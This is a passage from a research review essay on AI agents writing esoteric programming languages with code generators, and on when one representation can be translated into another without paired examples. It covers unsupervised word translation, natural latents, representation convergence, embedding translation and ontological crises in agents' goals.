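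| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

Two more sessions for each agent and language changed the scores by at most two problems. The models ran in different agent programs, but when Sharma and colleagues moved Opus and GPT-5.4 to the one Kimi used, each solved only one or two fewer problems per language. However, Kimi's score may come from an older model, because the paper's settings list it as "kimi-k2-thinking".

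The six agents' scores differ much less on ordinary programming. They all score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects. Kimi is within three points of Opus on that test but 76 points behind it in the unfamiliar languages.

Whitespace, in which no model had solved any problems, became the easiest of the four languages. According to the paper, before starting the first problem Opus wrote an 84-line program that turned readable commands such as "push" and "add" into the right spaces and tabs. But Sharma and colleagues state in their online summary that the agents solved Whitespace without building a generator, so it is hard to tell how much such programs helped.

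### What a generator keeps track of

The fourth problem is to read two whole numbers and print their sum, which takes one line of Python. Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character, and `.` prints one. The code between `[` and `]` repeats until the current cell is zero.

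A Brainfuck program reads numbers as characters, so the input "5 7" arrives as the codes 53, 32 and 55. The program can subtract 48 from each digit's code and add the results to get 12. But if it then adds 48 and prints the cell, the output is "<", the character with code 60. To output 12, it has to print "1" and then "2". The benchmark's tests also include negative numbers and 999 + 1, which doesn't fit in a single cell.

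Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, each in 115 characters or fewer. Its first attempt at the fourth problem, also written by hand, was 1,884 characters long and failed. It then wrote a Python library to generate Brainfuck, and the resulting 24,500-character program passed all six tests.

Suppose a value *a* is in cell 3, a total *t* is in cell 7, and the pointer is at cell 0. This code adds *a* to *t*:

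`>>>[->>>>+<<<<]`

The Brainfuck code moves three cells right to *a*. Then, until *a* is zero, it subtracts one from *a*, moves four cells right, adds one to *t* and moves back. In Opus's library, the same step is a single call, `move_to(a, t)`. The library works out how many arrows to print and records that the pointer is at cell 3. If Opus later moves *t* to cell 8, it changes one number in Python and runs the generator again. Someone editing the Brainfuck by hand would have to find and correct every group of arrows that leads to or from *t*.

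Adding *a* to *t* empties *a*, so the library also has a separate command that copies *a* first, using a spare cell. Another part of the library tracks which cells are free. Large numbers are stored in a row of cells, one for each decimal digit and one for the sign. GPT-5.4 wrote a generator with much the same structure.

Once these parts worked, Opus could reuse them. In a separate session with looser rules, it planned a program for the least common multiple by combining methods it had already developed for multiplication and the greatest common divisor. This reuse also helps explain why Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet.

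### Without a generator

To test how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98.

The agents didn't need Python in particular. When they had to write their generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. In Rust, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

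Sharma and colleagues prevented the agents from using generators by removing access to the command line, which an agent can also use for other things, such as running many tests at once. The drop without generators therefore probably overstates how much the generators alone contributed, but their effect could still be large, since the difference was 50 problems.

The result also suggests that much of the difficulty, at least in Brainfuck, comes from keeping thousands of characters consistent. GPT-5.4 solved nearly everything once a generator took over that bookkeeping, although the generator didn't make Brainfuck any more common in the training data. Sharma and Chopra had argued that models fail in these languages mainly because the languages are rare in training data, not because they are difficult to use. They reasoned that models can solve olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone should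 not reduce their scores to almost nothing. But proving a theorem takes a different skill from that kind of bookkeeping.

### Advice or working code

Weaker agents might do badly because they don't think of writing a generator, or because they can't write one that works. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three weaker agents help based mostly on Opus's sessions. One version was written advice to treat Python as a compiler and store numbers as decimal digits, with a list of functions to write. The other version added a small library of working Python code, without solved problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

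| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice hardly helped, although it was detailed enough to serve as a plan for the library. With the library, Sonnet did as well in Brainfuck as Opus had. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could therefore use a generator but had trouble building one. Haiku couldn't do much even with the library.

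The Brainfuck library was well suited to the test because it came from sessions on the same 80 problems and handled the decimal numbers that many of them require. The gain from the Befunge-98 library is more surprising. Its only code was a small simulator of the language, yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with it, up from 15. All the agents could already run Befunge-98 programs, so the ability to run them can't explain the gain. Perhaps it helped that the agent could read the simulator, change it and call it from its own scripts.

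More feedback didn't replace these skills. Sharma and colleagues varied how many times an agent could run its programs on each problem, from three to unlimited. As the limit rose, Opus solved more problems in both Befunge-98 and Brainfuck. Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near zero throughout.

### Translation outside the model

These models' weights didn't change during a session. An agent with a generator kept most of what it had worked out about Brainfuck in files, and reasoned about digits, signs and named cells in a language it knew well. Earlier models did something similar when GPT-4 wrote code to convert a reordered alphabet into numbers, and when GPT-5.1 translated enciphered exam questions into English before answering them.

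A translation map normally converts data from the new code back to the old one. A generator works in the opposite direction, because the agent has to write in the new code. This is easier in one respect, since the map doesn't have to be reversible. For example, many different Brainfuck programs add two numbers, and the generator can produce any of them.

The method depends on exact rules for the new code and a quick way to check results, and programming languages provide both. A newly documented human language has no interpreter that can run a sentence and check whether it means the right thing, so success in Brainfuck does not imply that an agent could teach itself such a language in the same way.

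### Comparing the two studies

The difference between GPT-5.4's 11.2% in March and its 99.7% in June is not a reliable measure of how much tools help. The March score may belong to GPT-5.2, and it covers one language, while the June score is an average over four. In June, the agents could also run programs without limit instead of revising them five times, and they could build on earlier solutions. Even without a generator, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems in June, compared with 5 for the best model in March. Comparisons within the June study are much more reliable because they change fewer things at once.

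The languages are also not completely new to the models. All of them have public documentation, and programmers have published tools that compile other languages into Brainfuck. The strongest agents may therefore have remembered the idea of a generator, and perhaps parts of its design. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such exposure. The June prompt also explained how to copy a cell and warned about reading digits as characters.

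Another objection is that few people could write these programs unaided, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability people have. Neither study tested a group of programmers. One *EsoLang-Bench* author solved most of the problems in all five languages using only the documentation and an interpreter, so the problems can be solved with the information the models had. But one person's results are weak evidence of how a typical programmer would do.

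The objection is strongest against the *EsoLang-Bench* website's claim that low scores expose memorisation rather than genuine reasoning. A person writing 24,500 characters of Brainfuck would also want a program to track the cells. If a person using one still counts as reasoning, then the June results are evidence that the strongest agents can reason about an unfamiliar language, and the low March scores partly reflect the lack of tools.

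A language invented after a model's training would be a better test, because the model could not have seen code or tools for it. Sharma and colleagues suggest this as future work. The designer could also make the language easy to write, which would separate the effect of unfamiliar notation from that of the tedious bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck hard for everyone.

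## When can one representation be translated into another?

The agents that wrote Brainfuck had a description of its rules. When no such description exists, we have to learn the translation map from data. This is an ordinary learning problem if we have paired examples, in which the same item appears in both codes. If we have only a separate collection of data in each code, the main clue is that the right map must make one collection look like the other. This clue is enough to identify the right map only if no wrong map does the same.

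### Symmetry

With two fair bits, all four strings are equally common. All 4! = 24 ways to match the old strings with the new ones reproduce the frequencies, so no amount of unpaired data can identify the right one.

Suppose instead that *a* is 1 in 60% of cases and *b* is 1 in 90%. The old strings now have four different frequencies: 4% for 00, 36% for 01, 6% for 10 and 54% for 11. Whatever symbols the new code uses, we can match each new string to an old one by how common it is. The hardest part is telling 4% from 6%, and about 700 strings are enough to get that right 95% of the time.

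If *a* is fair and only *b* is biased, 00 and 10 each occur 5% of the time, and 01 and 11 each occur 45% of the time. We can then recover *b*, but swapping 0 and 1 in *a* changes nothing we can observe. If *a* is the label, we can't tell from the data whether a translated predictor is always right or always wrong.

A symmetry is a map that rearranges the data without changing its distribution. If *S* is a symmetry of the old data and *g* is the right translation, then applying *S* and then *g* produces the same distribution as *g* alone. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that practically every continuous distribution has such symmetries. For example, if we replace each person's income with the one at the mirrored percentile, so that the 10th percentile becomes the 90th, the distribution of incomes stays the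 same, but the rich and the poor have swapped incomes.

Networks that learn to translate images without paired examples can learn the wrong translation. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) describes a test in which CycleGAN, a well-known network of this type, had to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. It could learn to turn each digit into a different one, because the output still looked like a normal set of digits.

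We therefore have to restrict the maps we consider, for example to those that preserve the distances between data points, as Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) do in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. If the points are spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation is still a symmetry. A cluster of extra points at one place rules out the rotations that move it, but not those that turn the sphere around it. A second, smaller cluster leaves only one reflection, and a third can remove that too. Syrota and colleagues prove that distributions normally have no distance-preserving symmetries. An arbitrarily small change to a distribution can remove all of them, and no sufficiently small change can then bring one back. This doesn't contradict the income example, because mirroring the percentiles changes the distances between incomes unless the distribution is symmetrical.

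A near-symmetry can be just as troublesome in practice. Syrota and colleagues tried to match the vectors of two networks that compress photographs of faces, without using paired examples. The method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts. In the other seven, it matched 87% to 99% of the faces to their mirror images and at most 11% to themselves. A collection of faces looks almost the same after a left-right flip, so the data contains little evidence against the mirrored map.

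If both collections contain the same items in an unknown order, the items can in principle be matched even when they evenly cover a sphere. Twenty random points on a sphere have an irregular pattern of distances, and only the right pairing reproduces it.

A single pair can also be enough. In the income example, one person we can identify in both lists shows whether the second list is reversed, unless that person is exactly at the median. Shrestha and colleagues prove a similar result for data with many features, assuming that each input feature affects only some of the outputs, in a pattern that distinguishes it from the others. The remaining wrong maps reorder the features or distort them one at a time, and a randomly chosen pair rules them all out with probability 1. For real images, where the assumptions hold only roughly, they recommend up to ten pairs.

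### Translating words without a dictionary

Human languages have few exact symmetries, which suggests that someone could translate between them with no dictionary at all. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. They started with word vectors, lists of 300 numbers that a program had computed for each word from the words around it in Wikipedia, separately for each language. "Cat" is close to "dog" in English and "gato" is close to "perro" in Spanish, so the two sets of vectors have similar shapes. The method then has four steps:

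1. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell rotated source vectors from target vectors, and adjust the rotation until the discriminator can't.
2. Among the common words, keep the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours.
3. Compute the rotation that fits those pairs best.
4. Translate each word as its nearest neighbour, with a correction for words that are close to too many others.

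Allowing only rotations greatly narrows the search. A rotation in 300 dimensions is determined by 44,850 numbers, whereas there are 200,000 factorial ways to pair up two vocabularies of 200,000 words.

Without a dictionary, the method's first choice was a correct Spanish translation for 81.7% of 1,500 English words. A rotation computed from a dictionary of 5,000 words got 81.4%. For German, the figures were 74.0% without a dictionary and 73.5% with one. The dictionary helped with Russian (51.7% with it, 44.0% without) and Chinese (42.7% with it, 32.5% without).

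*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tests the same method on more languages. It also tests a simple alternative that uses words spelled the same in both languages, such as many names, as ready-made pairs. The table gives the percentage of words translated correctly.

| Languages | No pairs | Identical words as pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
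| English to Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| English to Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| English to Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English to Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| English to Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English to Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Estonian to Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 |

Distance between languages is only part of the explanation. The method worked fairly well on Hungarian but not on Finnish, although Hungarian is no more closely related to English. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that certain kinds of grammar are harder to match with English. Increasing the text to 1.7 billion words still left accuracy on Finnish at zero.

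The method also failed on English and Spanish when the texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. When both sets of vectors were trained on Wikipedia but with different algorithms, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 0.0%. The similarity in shape therefore depends on the training text and algorithm as well as on the languages.

In about one run in ten, the method did roughly as well on Estonian, Finnish and Greek as it did on Turkish, so the vectors evidently contained enough structure to match, but the training usually failed to find it. *LNMap* (2020) reports that a later method by Artetxe and colleagues, which starts by comparing each word's pattern of similarities to other words, was much more robust.

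Søgaard and colleagues also tried to predict when the method would work. They linked each word to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting networks in the two languages. The more similar the networks were, the better the translations, with a correlation of 0.89 across the eight language pairs. But calculating this similarity required a dictionary, so the measure is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them in a language nobody can translate.

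*Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026) notes that speech recordings and unrelated text aren't generally enough to determine how to transcribe the speech. They are enough if we know the syllable boundaries and the language meets some mild conditions.

### When the speakers talk about different things

Wikipedia covers many of the same subjects in every language. Sperm whales presumably don't discuss most of them, so a translation of their calls wouldn't look like a typical sample of English. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) therefore replace the collection of English texts with a prior, which assigns every English text a probability based on how plausible it is as a translation. They choose the translator whose outputs are most plausible overall.

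One example uses three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Suppose we know that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat small crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" must mean "shark". Sharks also eat "eog", which must mean "salmon", and salmon eat "bennog", which must mean "herring".

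In the general version, each language is a graph in which points stand for concepts and arrows for facts that connect them. The English graph has *n* concepts with an average of *d* arrows each, the other language has *r* of these concepts, and *α* measures how far the two graphs agree, from 0 to 1. With *m* sentences, the share of sentences that the best-scoring translator gets wrong is, with 99% probability, at most a constant times

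log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

More text shrinks only the part that contains *m*. The rest comes from symmetries that more text can't resolve. If sharks eat two kinds of fish and we know nothing else about either fish, the two fish's names are interchangeable. Such symmetries become rarer as *d* grows, so a language that expresses more facts about each thing needs less common ground.

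Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse languages with no internal structure, where the only shared knowledge is that certain statements are nonsense in both. For these languages, the error is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible translators, divided by *α* times the number of sentences, as long as there are fewer sentences than texts in the language. Learning from paired translations has a similar bound, so learning without pairs may not require much more data.

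These results don't show how long it takes to find the best translator. The tests of the graph model used artificial languages with only 9 and 10 concepts. The graphs were also random, and random graphs with enough arrows rarely have symmetries, so the theory largely assumes the lack of symmetry that makes translation possible.

### Hidden variables that others can compute

Two agents can also receive the same data and make the same predictions, yet explain the data with different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent, Alice, can be certain that her variable is a function of whatever variable the other, Bob, uses.

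They divide the data into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as measurements from two distant regions of a gas. Alice and Bob must agree on this division and give the same probability to every outcome. Each agent's variable must also account for the whole connection between the parts. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Independence: given Λ, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂.
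- Recoverability: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it very precisely from either of two regions of the gas, and once we know it, the exact positions of molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

To prove that Bob's variable determines a natural latent Λ, we start from recoverability, which means that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Fixing the value of Bob's variable makes *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. They are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Bob's variable therefore goes with exactly one value of Λ.

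No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ as his variable, since it accounts for its own connection with *X*₂, or he could use *X*₂. So Alice's variable must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the recoverability condition.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. They nearly always have the same majority, and someone who saw only the second batch would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem guarantees that an agent who thinks in terms of the bias can work out Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits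 of uncertainty on average.

The majority isn't a natural latent itself, because knowing it doesn't make the batches independent. If the first batch has 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, which we couldn't predict from "mostly heads" alone.

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from each part and the parts are independent once we know it. Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time have no exact natural latent. All four combinations can occur, so the only quantity that each bit determines with certainty is a constant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the bits independent. Alice could use the first bit as her variable and Bob the second. Their predictions would be identical, but each would have 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other's variable. If the bits agreed 99.9% of the time, the uncertainty would be only 0.011 bits,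 so either bit would be a good approximate natural latent.

Re-encoding *X*₁ and *X*₂ separately, each with any invertible function, preserves both conditions, but a code that mixes the two parts can break them. The theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists. Finding that function may still require a lot of data or computation.

### Comparing trained networks

Two trained networks usually represent what they have learned in different coordinates, but we can run the same inputs through both and collect as many pairs of representations as we like. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, then measure how much accuracy the combined network loses. If the loss is small, the later layers can use what the other network's early layers extracted. The result depends on the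 connecting layer, which may be too simple to make the translation or powerful enough to do much of the task itself.

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, describe each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items, called anchors. They need no connecting layer. Suppose two anchors have vectors at 0° and 90° and a third item is at 30°. Its cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.87 and 0.50, and these stay the same if another network rotates all three vectors by 40°. Both networks have to process the same anchors, so the anchors are paired examples.

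Rotations don't account for every difference between networks. Syrota and colleagues trained image-compressing networks on pictures of clothing, with two different rules for how the vectors should be spread out. They then tried to match each of 10,000 test images to its vector in the other network. The two networks had kept the same information in differently shaped spaces, so a flexible map fitted on pairs of vectors for the same image ranked the right image first for 99.8% of them, but the best rotation did so for only 7.1%.

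This also makes methods that look for a rotation without pairs fail. The best existing unpaired method found the right image 6.5% of the time. Syrota and colleagues' method reached 87.1% because it measures the distance between two vectors by how much the decoded image changes on the way from one to the other. Distances measured this way had a correlation above 0.97 between the two networks, compared with 0.61 for ordinary distances between the vectors. Relative representations received class labels in place of matched anchors, so this study didn't test them under ideal conditions. They found the right image 52.5% of the time on handwritten digits and 44.5% on faces, using networks trained with the same rule.

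### Do networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one network is trained on text and another on images, and converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is true, translating between representations should get easier over time.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they used an image network to find the ten nearest images, and for its caption, they used a language model to find the ten nearest captions. The score is the average fraction of image-caption pairs that the two lists share. Better language models scored higher, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. Unrelated representations would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

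In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures of similarity between two networks' representations tend to rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Many of these measures compare the two spaces as a whole, and the score expected by chance depends on the number of values in each vector. For independent random vectors with *d* values each, linear CKA, a popular measure, averages about *d*/(*n* + *d*) on *n* inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two sets of such vectors would score about 0.06 with 64 values per vector and 0.8 with 4,096. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck.

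To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs many times and recalculate the score, repeating the search for the best layers each time. A score within the normal range for shuffled pairs becomes zero, and higher scores are rescaled so that the maximum is still 1. After this correction, most of the convergence on whole-space measures disappeared. Networks for text and images still agreed on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, and present it as a refinement of the earlier findings, not a refutation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures which lost their trend also compare different things from those which kept it, so the contrast is not simply between large and small scales.

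A separate criticism is that the neighbour score depends on the size of the collection. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to as many as a million, the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks grew weaker. Correcting for chance doesn't solve this problem, because a larger collection requires the networks to agree on much finer details. The nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier may be any pictures of dogs in a small collection, but all terriers in a large one.

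High agreement doesn't guarantee that translation is possible without pairs, either. If both networks spread the same items evenly around a circle in the same order, their neighbour lists would match perfectly, but every rotation of the circle would fit unpaired samples equally well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the related point that success without pairs also depends on whether each space alone determines the right match. It reports a score that predicted this success better than the neighbour score on four collections of captions.

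### Translating text embeddings

Search engines and similar systems often store a vector for each document, called a text embedding. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger form of the Platonic hypothesis, that one can learn to translate one model's embeddings into another's without examples of the same text embedded by both. Their method, vec2vec, maps embeddings from either model into a shared space, and from there into the other model's space. As in the word method, training uses discriminators to make the translated vectors resemble real ones. It also penalises translations that don't return to the original vector when translated back, or that change how similar two texts' embeddings are.

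They trained on a million passages for each model, and no passage was used for more than one. To test a translation, they checked whether the right vector was the closest among 8,192 candidates, or 800 for tweets. The table gives the range over different pairs of models.

| Test data | Average cosine similarity to the right vector | Right vector closest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 0.74 to 0.92 | 82% to 100% |
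| Tweets | 0.67 to 0.90 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 0.66 to 0.91 | 1% to 100% |
| To or from CLIP (questions and answers) | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0% to 72% |

Six of the 20 model pairs in the first three rows were easy cases, because both models were built from the same earlier network, BERT. On the questions and answers, comparing their vectors directly, without translation, gave the right match at least 99% of the time. For the other 14 pairs, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while vec2vec gave the right match at least 82% of the time, so the main result doesn't depend on the easy cases.

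Cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether a translation succeeded. For one pair of models, a standard matching method reached a cosine similarity of 0.85 but almost never found the right vector, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and found it 95% of the time. Some models produce vectors that all point in similar directions, so even a wrong match has a high cosine similarity.

The low scores on medical records show that a map learned on one subject may not work on another, even with the same two models. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. In a test on one pair of models, removing either the round-trip penalty or the similarity penalty reduced accuracy from 91% to zero. Accuracy was 1% with 10,000 vectors from the source model and 81% with 50,000.

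The results matter for security because a thief who steals only a database of embeddings could translate them into the embedding space of a known model, then use existing tools to reconstruct some of the text. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed some information about the original email in 80% of a sample of 50 company emails.

Syrota and colleagues point out a weakness in relying on this shared geometry. A common way of training embedding models pushes the vectors to spread evenly over a sphere, the most symmetrical arrangement possible. If training fully succeeded, every rotation would be an equally good translation. The success of vec2vec suggests that real embeddings are still uneven enough to match.

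### Goals defined in variables that no longer exist

No exact translation exists when the recorded variables change, which is a problem for any goal or label defined in the old variables. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined through the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, which would leave the goal undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

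De Blanc proposes a map *φ* from each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one. If *U* gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of *U* over that distribution. To find *φ*, de Blanc chooses it together with a map in the opposite direction, so that each model can be used in place of the other. Translating a state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the new model. Both models should also predict nearly the same observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch with KL divergence.

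In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and then learns that there are five. The best map matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and matches the new middle position with each of the two old inner positions about half the time. The right end therefore has a value of 1 and every other position has a value of 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the new second position would have a value of 1, and the middle would have a compromise value of about 0.5 that nobody chose.

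The corridor is symmetrical, but the agent doesn't confuse its two ends, because its sensors and its "left" and "right" actions stay the same in both models. These shared sensors and actions work like paired examples. If the agent also received new sensors and controls with unknown labels, a map that reversed the corridor would fit equally well and could send the agent to the wrong end. De Blanc leaves changes of sensors and controls to later work, and describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

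The same approach shows that splitting a category is harmless. For example, each of the three new diagnosis codes for microscopic blood in the urine maps to the one old code. Merging categories does cause difficulty, because a rule that applied to tuberculosis confirmed by culture has no exact equivalent for the merged code A15.7. At best, we can estimate the probability that the old rule would have applied.

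Stuart Armstrong introduced the broader term "model splintering" in 2020 for cases where the concepts of one model of the world break down in another. The definition of death is an example. Heartbeat, breathing and brain activity used to stop at nearly the same time, so it hardly mattered which of them defined death. Ventilators then allowed the heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. There were now several natural ways to extend the instruction "keep the patient alive" to these new cases, and they gave conflicting answers even though they had agreed on all the earlier cases.

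De Blanc would average over the possible translations, whereas Armstrong treats disagreement among them as a warning. Armstrong proposes looking for simple ways to restate the goal in the new model that match the original goal on familiar cases. If these restatements conflict, the system should become more cautious or ask people what they want. Armstrong regards splintering as a matter of degree and hopes that systems can learn to handle much of it themselves.

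Translation depends on noticing that the representation has changed, which the data may not show. A record with the code A15.7 looks complete, and nothing in it shows that the code came from a merger. To discover the merger, a system would need outside information, such as the official guide to the two code lists.
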